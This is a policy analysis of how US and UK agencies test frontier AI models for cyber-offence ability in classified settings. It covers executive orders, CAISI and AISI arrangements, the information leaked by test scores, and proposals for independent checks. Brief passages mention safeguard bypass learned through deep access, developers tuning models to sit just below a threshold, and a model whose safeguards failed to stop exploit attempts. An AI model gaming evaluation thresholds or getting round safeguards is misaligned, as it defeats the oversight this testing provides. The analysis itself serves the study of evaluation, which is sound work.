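To copy the NNSA's method, a cyber agency would first need access to commercial models and the authority to test them. In October 2024, President Biden assigned classified cyber testing to the NSA. In June 2026, President Trump replaced that mandate with one that gives the NSA more power and the Commerce Department less. The UK has published no comparable order, but its testing body, AISI, has published far more results than the US has.

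### Biden's division of labour

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, to lead voluntary unclassified tests of frontier models before release. The tests would cover cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, and other risks. Agencies that held the relevant secrets would add voluntary classified tests.

The text that the Biden White House published described the NSA's task in only two sentences. The agency had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how well models could "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations.

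To measure how much a model speeds up hacking, the NSA needs to know how long its operators take without it. If they take ten days to get into a certain kind of network, and four days with the model's help, the model has made them two and a half times as fast. An outside evaluator could run a similar experiment with volunteers, but wouldn't know how long a government's own hackers take, which is probably secret too.

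Biden's instructions for testing AI models for nuclear risks were much more detailed than those for cyber testing. The NNSA had to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, write automated evaluations, and work out how to move companies' models into its facilities quickly and securely. It had 30 days after receiving a model to complete an initial evaluation. The Department of Energy also had to report to the president every year on the findings and on whether its methods were adequate. Biden did not give the NSA a deadline for testing each model or ask it for an annual report.

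He did require every agency that tested models to send its results to the Commerce institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute would then be the main channel for warning developers whose models could seriously harm public safety. If the NSA found that a model could describe the secret flaw in the backup program, for example, the institute was supposed to contact the company, but it might not have been allowed to explain the problem.

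The NSA's 120-day deadline passed in February 2025, a month after Trump took office. It is not publicly clear whether the agency met it.

### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The Commerce Department's institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The agreements let it receive major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The briefing notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include other frontier developers.

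The Trump administration kept the institute, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, alongside agencies with relevant expertise. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Edwards reported that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships that had been renegotiated to fit the plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

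The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, often of models with reduced or no safeguards. They also let evaluators from several agencies take part through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. This could combine CAISI's relationships with developers and other agencies' classified knowledge. For example, CAISI could arrange access to a model with its safeguards removed, and an NSA specialist could grade the answers about backup software. However, the specialist might not be allowed to show CAISI's staff the answer key, since membership of the taskforce would not clear everyone to evaluate the same test.

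By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The count doesn't show how many concerned cyberattacks or used classified material. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements have the same terms for classified testing as the three new ones.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May 2026. The White House called off the ceremony hours beforehand, and Trump said of the order that he "didn't like aspects of it", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later. Section 3 of the order deals with testing, and the table compares it with Biden's memorandum.

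| | October 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops classified cyber tests | The NSA, in coordination with the Commerce institute | The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Commerce Department's role | Leads unclassified testing and contact with developers | Must be consulted, through NIST |
| Who receives the results | The Commerce institute, within 30 days where secrecy allows | Developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
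| Time with a model | Not set for cyber tests | Up to 30 days |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The three lead agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmarking process and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to designating a particular model, though most commentators take it to mean designation. Either way, the NSA director makes the final decision on a central part of the process and doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department.

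The order is vague about the sequence of events. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with the government to choose those partners. But officials presumably need to test the model to decide whether it is covered, and the order doesn't specify whether that testing counts towards the 30 days.

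Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 March. A full 30 days of government access would have to begin by 30 January. If the developer asks for a determination on 15 January and the NSA takes three weeks, the answer arrives on 5 February. That leaves only 24 days, unless the developer delays its release or has already given the NSA enough access during the first test.

This timetable is hard to apply to models that a company keeps for its own use. The developer may ask about such a model, but without a planned release to partners, there is no date to count back 30 days from. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from a US think tank, Rosen and O'Brien argued that the NSA should explicitly consider internal models because companies often use their most capable models privately long before release. The collection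 also criticised the order for covering only cyber ability and giving independent evaluators no apparent role in the benchmark. Government staff alone may struggle to keep up with the number of new models.

### The protections for developers

The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk of leaks by insiders. It also provides for limits on use, which could stop an agency that received a model for testing from using it in operations. The order leaves the details to the voluntary framework.

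Companies may struggle to enforce these promises, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court. A developer would need a separate contract or another law to sue over a leak. The Congressional Research Service also warned that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. Developers that take part may also face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results.

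Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model whatever the test finds. Rosen and O'Brien's collection urged the government to say clearly how companies should act on findings before release, because the order doesn't.

But developers had reason to suspect they were under some pressure to participate. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* lists other sources of leverage, including government contracts and research funding. Refusing the NSA access could be expensive for a company that sells to the Pentagon, even though the order contains no penalty for refusing.

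### The loss of Biden's reporting channel

Three days after the order, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the new memorandum as an instruction to the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

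The classified benchmark largely replaced the NSA's old testing task, but neither of Trump's documents replaced the requirement to send results to the Commerce institute, and the new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI may still receive results through the taskforce or informal contacts, but there is no longer an explicit duty to send them. The detailed nuclear testing duties were also dropped, although the NNSA can presumably continue such work under its general powers.

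The new memorandum does give the NSA related work. The NSA and other departments had until early October to form partnerships with willing companies, and these partnerships could include joint red-teaming. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security by the same date. These methods seem meant mainly for systems that agencies use themselves, but some could also help evaluators measure what a commercial model can do.

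The memorandum also called for a plan for high-security computing facilities and an AI test range, if Congress provides money. The facilities could ease the chip shortage that hampered the NSA's testing in the spring. Another provision began work on a national security reserve of AI specialists from outside government, similar to one LawAI had proposed. The provision doesn't specify that reservists will get clearances in advance, and without clearances they could be of little use in a classified test.

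### What became public after the deadline

In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished by its August deadline and talks about next steps had begun. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials to discuss the framework, but the White House announced no agreements.

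OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, Campus Technology reported, citing Politico. They asked to continue A/B testing without government interference, and the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups and compares the results. Developers may test many versions of a model this way, and a new government review of each would slow them down considerably. Without those reviews, some people might use a version that government testers had never seen. How much this matters depends on how much the versions may differ, which is not public.

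The framework reportedly covers proprietary models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. If "state of the art" is part of the actual threshold, a model could drop out of the category when competitors overtake it, even though it would be as dangerous as before. But most new frontier models might soon pass a fixed threshold, given how quickly models solved AISI's hardest range. Designation would then be little help in deciding which of them needed the most attention.

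The White House also told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The NSA can still test these models, and in one respect they are the easiest to test using classified information, because the agency can run them on a classified machine without needing the developer's permission or revealing its questions. But it would normally have to wait until the developer had published the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. A warning before release would therefore be more useful for an open-weight model than for one that its developer can switch off.

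On 27 August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said there were many conversations in the industry, especially among frontier developers, but he named no companies and did not say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show the programme was fully operating.

The NSA was already running another kind of secret test. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing current and former officials, reported that the agency had been running critical tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks. One former official said that ending the use of Mythos would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Such tests can reveal dangers that no practice range could, because the targets are real and some of the agency's knowledge about them is secret.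 They don't replace a benchmark, since foreign networks change and the NSA can't easily test every model on the same target under the same conditions.

The NSA has mixed interests in deciding which models to designate as covered. Designation gives the government a reason to ask for early access, which the NSA wants for its own operations as well as for testing. That could tempt it to set the threshold low. It also needs developers' goodwill, which could tempt it to leave a model out when a company objects. There is no public evidence that either has happened, and the agency's operational experience also makes it competent to write the test.

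By December 2026 there was no public sign that the NSA director had designated any model, not even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had placed at its highest cyber danger level. There was also no public account of a completed run of the benchmark. This is weak evidence that neither had happened, since the order doesn't require an announcement. The encryption warnings that month showed that the NSA was acting on discoveries by AI companies, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions no designation.

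### The Super Intelligence Force and CAISSI

Trump ordered the use of the term "super intelligence" on 29 September, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By October the NSA (2026) was referring to its Super Intelligence Security Center, presumably the renamed AI Security Center.

Trump announced a more substantial change on 4 October, when he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. It will consult AI developers, companies that run critical infrastructure, and consumer and religious groups, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

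Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's role. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due around the start of February 2027. The force will also review how the government learns about AI-related breaches and recommend improvements under existing powers.

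Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives the Director of National Intelligence no specific part in the cyber benchmark, so Clayton's appointment could bring in an influential official from outside the original arrangement. He could recommend more money for testing, a different threshold or better reporting between agencies. But as far as the public record shows, the power to designate models remains with the NSA director, and the force does not share it.

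CAISI's position is weaker. One permanent director lasted days and the next a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. It receives $10 million a year, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of a November Associated Press report. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI to report informally to a White House office. This might bring it more money and attention, though critics fear political pressure on its findings. Senator Budd had already written about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

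CAISSI still does unclassified work. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed under a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But with so little money and no permanent head, CAISSI depends heavily on other agencies' specialists and computers for classified cyber tests.

### The British arrangement

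AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is not a regulator and relies on developers to provide their models voluntarily. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to figures reported by América TeVé. This helps explain how it can build large practice networks and test several companies' models on them, as it did with Zero Energy.

Most of the UK government's cyber secrets are held outside the AI Security Institute (AISI). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on defence against cyber attack, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. When ministers changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would build on the NCSC's expertise and work with the national security community. This gives AISI a way to consult people who know secret techniques, much as the TRAINS Taskforce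 does for CAISI, but AISI's own testers may not be able to see what those people know.

In its job advertisements, AISI has usually required only a basic check of identity, employment history and criminal record, and has preferred candidates who could also pass a counter-terrorism check. Regular access to Secret material normally requires a further level of vetting called Security Check, and regular access to Top Secret material requires Developed Vetting. Some AISI posts need higher clearances, but there is no public count of the staff who hold them. An ordinary AISI tester is therefore probably not a cleared evaluator, despite working for the government.

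This helps recruitment. AISI has invited applications from people of any nationality for many of its posts, whereas a US classified team is generally limited to citizens. Higher British clearances usually depend on several years' residence in the UK, so a foreign specialist may be able to start on unclassified tests and qualify for more sensitive work later. Nationality would still matter for some intelligence posts.

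No public account describes AISI running a standing classified cyber benchmark. AISI may well have done some classified work with the NCSC, but the published range results would not show it. Those results are useful because outsiders can read the test conditions and compare models, but AISI built the test networks without needing to disclose any secret technique. The UK has been more open about its testing than the US, but there is less public evidence that it has addressed the problem of testing models for secret knowledge.

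AISI also depends on American companies and law. As worded, the US export order of June 2026 would have required a licence for AISI's non-American staff to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it is unclear what happened to any tests then in progress. British officials can't count on receiving the NSA's results instead. In his new memorandum, Trump asks the State Department to plan how to share intelligence findings about foreign AI with allies, but he gives no similar instruction for classified tests of American models. AISI could therefore publish a reassuring result about an American model without knowing that the NSA had found something worse.

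## What can be reported, and who can check it

An evaluator with a security clearance who finds a secret technique in a model's answers may not be allowed to tell the developer that the answer is right. The developer already has the answer in its logs, but among thousands of others that are wrong, out of date or widely known, so marking it correct would reveal the secret to the engineers.

US officials have long had the same problem with newspapers and published research. The federal rules on nuclear secrets, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), forbid anyone with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the classification status or accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, because a comment can do more damage than the publication did. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014)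 extends the ban to other kinds of classified information. It defines a comment as anything that would help a person without access find the secret or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Staff may read such material and collect articles on a subject like uranium centrifuges, but they must not collect only the articles that contain secrets.

The policy also warns staff against using "no comment" selectively. Suppose a developer sends an agency ten answers about backup software. If the evaluator says that nine are wrong and declines to discuss the tenth, she has confirmed that the tenth is right. The department advises staff to refuse to discuss the whole subject, which here would mean marking none of the answers, even those that are obviously wrong. An agency can also give away a secret by contacting developers only when it has found something, because they will treat any contact as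 a positive result. It would do better to report on a fixed date, whatever it finds.

The department's policy binds its own staff and concerns published material, so it doesn't directly govern what the NSA tells a developer about a private test. But the NSA's staff also must not disclose secrets to people without access, and confirming a secret discloses it. The department allows exceptions for safety, the environment and public health. A cyber agency would need a similar exception if it found a model giving a dangerous technique to ordinary users.

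### A summary with the secrets taken out

The usual workaround is to write two documents, one public and one classified. The nuclear rules recommend moving secrets into a classified addendum when it is important to tell the public as much as possible. A government reviewer must then check the rest before release.

Suppose the full report says the model found the agency's secret flaw in the backup program in seven of ten attempts. The public version might say the model can find serious flaws in some widely used business software. That is true and safe to publish, but the developer could probably have learned it from its own tests.

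Some reports are hard to split into secret and open parts. When officials classify a nuclear document because of its selection of facts, the rules don't let them mark individual paragraphs as one or the other. A set of test questions drawn from public sources could be hard to split for the same reason.

### How much a score gives away

The information in a score can be measured in bits. One bit is the information a person gets from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely.

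Suppose an agency asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions, and the developer can see the questions and the model's answers but has no idea which answers are right. If the agency marks every answer, the developer learns the whole answer key, or 100 bits, since a wrong "yes" means the right answer is "no". If the agency releases only the total number of correct answers, there are 101 possible results, from 0 to 100, so the developer learns at most log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits, on average. The actual average is about 4.4 bits, because totals near 50 are much more likely than the rest.

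| What the agency releases | Most the developer can learn, on average | What the developer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A mark for each question | 100 bits | Block the particular answers that matter |
| A score for each of ten subjects, with ten questions each | 34.6 bits | Strengthen safeguards in the worst subjects |
| A total score | 6.7 bits | Compare one version of the model with another |
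| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Decide whether to delay or restrict the model |

These averages understate how much a high score reveals about the answer key. If the model scores 97, only 161,700 of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible answer keys remain, and each of the model's answers has a 97% chance of being right. Reporting only the total score protects the key well when the model is guessing, but hardly at all when it does very well, which is when the agency most needs to report the result.

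Reporting only a pass or fail is safer. If the agency fails any model that scores 70 or more, the developer of a model that scored 97 learns only that at least 70 answers were right. Its engineers can't tell whether the problem is what the model knows about backup software, ciphers or power stations. They can delay the release, restrict who uses the model or tighten every safeguard, but they can't check whether a narrower fix would have been enough.

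Repeated tests also weaken the protection. A developer that could submit its own answer sheets could change one answer at a time and see whether the total rose or fell by one. After 100 submissions, it would know every correct answer. A more efficient method would need fewer submissions, but no method using only the totals could guarantee finding all the answers in fewer than 16. An agency should therefore limit the number of scored attempts or keep replacing its questions.

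One confirmed answer may do more harm than the other 99 together, but counting bits treats all the questions as equally sensitive. The calculation also assumes that the developer has the transcript. If the agency runs the test in its own cloud and keeps the questions and answers, it can release a mark for every numbered question and give away very little, because the developer's engineers wouldn't know what any of the marks referred to.

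### What developers and allies can learn

Executive Order 14409 lets officials decide which results to share with developers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit on AI policy, presumes that companies will learn their own models' scores, but points out that developers without clearances may not. Hickok adds that many of the security staff who protect critical infrastructure will not learn them either.

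Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what the model can do. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, so he knows what the agency would want to protect. The middle tier would matter most to engineers. It would suit findings that the public doesn't need but that disclose no technique, such as "the model is unusually good at attacking this class of device". Nguyen and his co-authors want officials to define the tiers before the first classified finding, because they expect secrecy to spread where nobody has limited it.

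Allied governments can receive classified results if US officials approve the release, but a British minister who read them might be unable to show them to most of AISI's staff. Allies without that approval would see only the public rating. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them, and the agency's hacking of foreign networks does give them a reason not to. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments on any new standards body, which would let those governments examine its testing methods even if they never saw the secret questions.

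### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators get no classified results, so what they can check depends on what developers give them. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to the model itself. Black-box access lets an evaluator send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine everything and retrain the model.

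They also consider how much information an evaluator gets and how long she has. An evaluator who doesn't know which safeguards are on may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Before release, evaluators may have no access, a few days, or more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 30 days available to the US government.

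Developers have reason to be cautious about granting deep access. An evaluator who has it learns how to get past the safeguards, and one who works for several companies could carry technical knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with the legal and technical controls that auditors use in other industries. For now, developers usually grant access one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement, according to Nguyen and colleagues. This gives evaluators who expect to need access to the next model a reason to soften their criticism of the current one.

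Better access to models would let outside evaluators check the unclassified part of the government's work, though it would not give them classified information. If officials published a cyber rating for a model, evaluators could run public tests on the same model to see whether the rating was plausible. They would need lasting access to that exact version, which developers often replace within months.

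### What Congress and the public can learn

Members of Congress don't need clearances, and the intelligence committees can ask for secret briefings. Senator Warner's account of Mythos came from one of the officials in charge. But Hickok found nothing in the order that requires an unclassified summary for Congress or gives GAO a role. She also sees no way for the public to obtain the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests.

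On 3 August 2026, Warner and four other Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the administration. According to Campus Technology, they asked how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

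Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had just finished its voluntary testing framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework in a letter dated 9 September, about a week after the senators' deadline (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

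Much like the public, companies that buy AI models may eventually hear that a model has been through government testing. But Campus Technology points out that they won't know which tests officials ran, what counted as a pass or how the model compares with its rivals.

### The halt in CAISI's public reports

Until 2026, CAISI's reports were the main public source of the US government's own test results. In June, within days of Executive Order 14409, the press reported that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing them. According to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The centre would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

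Senator Budd, a Republican, addressed his letter about the halt to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt. His letter, Khanna (2026), also cites reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

The halt was partial at first, and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still came out in July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that La Nación ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

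The story contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards. The comparison is imperfect because a report on a cyber test could help an attacker, unlike crash data. But CAISI published unclassified work, so protecting secret techniques doesn't explain the halt. Officials may have worried about embarrassing US companies or about several agencies giving conflicting results. Without a public explanation, critics have reason to suspect that officials wanted to avoid embarrassing the companies.

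### The argument over secret thresholds

The critics mostly accept that some of the testing has to be secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, concedes that a security review before release is reasonable and that the government should classify some technical detail. But she objects that developers can't find out what puts a model under review. She thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether its model will be reviewed.

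She also wants a developer to receive written reasons for an adverse decision, with secret passages removed, and to be able to appeal to a different authority. Defenders of the order can reply that designation doesn't block a release, so there is nothing to appeal. That reply has been less convincing since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. An appeal would still be difficult if the decisive evidence were a secret technique, because the developer would need lawyers and engineers with security clearances to contest it, and smaller companies may have neither.

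De Mooy wants a model to go ahead by default if the government does not finish its review in time. This would protect developers from an endless review, but the review would be only as good as the government's staff and computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a framework for mandatory CAISI tests that has a similar deadline. An agency short of classified computing could easily let a dangerous model through because it had not finished the review.

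In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, while nobody outside the NSA has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. Other agencies help develop the benchmark, but they can't overrule the director and might well lack the knowledge to notice an error in the NSA's answer key.

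The administration has said little in public to defend the secrecy, so the best arguments for it come from others, including people who criticize it. Hickok accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Campus Technology adds that published tests could give attackers a guide to improving their systems. Published questions would also end up in training data, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

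Nguyen and colleagues add that the findings could be valuable secrets, and that any body testing every frontier model would become a prime target for spies. They also worry that with too little secret testing, the US might learn about a dangerous ability from an adversary. In IAPS' *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, Brianna Rosen comments favourably, counting classified benchmarks among several steps towards a more systematic approach.

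These arguments justify hiding the questions, the answers and most of the details of a failure. They are weaker reasons to hide the general kind of ability that triggers a review, and they barely apply to the number of models reviewed or the time each review took. If the NSA disclosed that it tested six models last year, a foreign intelligence service would learn little of use.

Existing rules forbid officials to classify nuclear information to hide an error or prevent embarrassment, and Executive Order 13526 has a similar ban for other secrets. People with access can challenge a classification. Under the nuclear rules, the agency must give a first response within 60 days, and the challenger can appeal if the agency hasn't answered after 180 days. Members of the public can propose declassifying nuclear information, but they have to describe it, which is hard to do for a test they have never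 seen.

### Who could check the NSA's work

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centres, private organisations that do long-term work for a sponsoring agency. She suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI developers for money.

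A centre could check the NSA's grading without repeating the whole test. If the NSA had misgraded one answer in ten, an assessor who regraded 30 at random would find at least one mistake about 96% of the time. The assessor would still need access to the relevant compartments, which the NSA might not grant.

These centres offer good access and are independent of developers, but they are less independent of the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* praises such centres for their objectivity and their alignment with the sponsoring agency's priorities. These qualities could conflict if a centre funded by the Pentagon had to criticise the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Under Liu's plan, cleared agencies would also keep the final decision. A centre sponsored by another department would be better, especially if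 it sent its findings to the intelligence committees as well as the NSA.

De Mooy's main proposal is to publish the threshold at which a model must be tested but keep the test itself secret. Export-control rules have long combined published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, with classified methods of assessment. For AI, the usual threshold is the amount of computing used in training, set at 10²⁶ operations in several US proposals and 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. Developers can measure this in advance, but De Mooy admits it is a poor guide to danger. More efficient methods need less computing, and further training can add a dangerous ability without crossing the threshold.

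A trigger based on public cyber tests would track the danger more closely, though officials would have to replace the tests as models saturated them. It could also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but has learned a leaked secret, so the NSA would need the power to request other models too. A public trigger would let anyone see whether the government had skipped a model that met the published conditions, but it would not give outsiders access to secret results or allow an independent observer into the testing.

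De Mooy also wants annual public statistics on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, along with unclassified summaries for Congress. If officials added a classified annex, as the senators suggested for their own reply, the intelligence committees would see the details. Because there are only a few frontier developers, readers could probably work out which model had failed, and a foreign intelligence service might learn which weights were worth stealing. That risk seems tolerable, since a restricted release would attract attention anyway. The bigger weakness is that the agency would write both the statistics and the annex, so reporting alone would not provide an independent check.

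An inspector general could check those reports. De Mooy proposes that if the reviewing agency fails to publish what it is required to, someone should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Inspectors general have wide access to their agencies' records and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, so review by them comes closest of all these proposals to providing both access and independence. Their independence is limited because the president can remove them, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Their auditors could establish whether the NSA applied the same threshold to every company and met its deadlines, but they would need outside technical help to judge the quality of the questions.

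The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would rely on private verifiers instead. Fathom, a non-profit that has long promoted the idea, explains that the government would license competing organisations to check whether AI companies had adequately reduced catastrophic risks. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Even Fathom wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

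Private verifiers would be more independent of the NSA than a Pentagon-funded centre, but their independence from developers would depend on who chose and paid them. Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Competition among verifiers could make this worse if developers shopped around for the most lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts the need to build a private industry from scratch for about five frontier developers, and thinks government-run assessment might be faster and more independent.

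Fathom's account does not mention giving verifiers clearances or access to secret techniques, so a verifier could approve a model without knowing that the NSA had found something alarming. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a small cleared group in the intelligence agencies that would use secret intelligence to help outsiders improve their tests, but would not write the tests itself. The group's hints, like the NNSA's warning signs, would have to be too broad to point to a particular secret.
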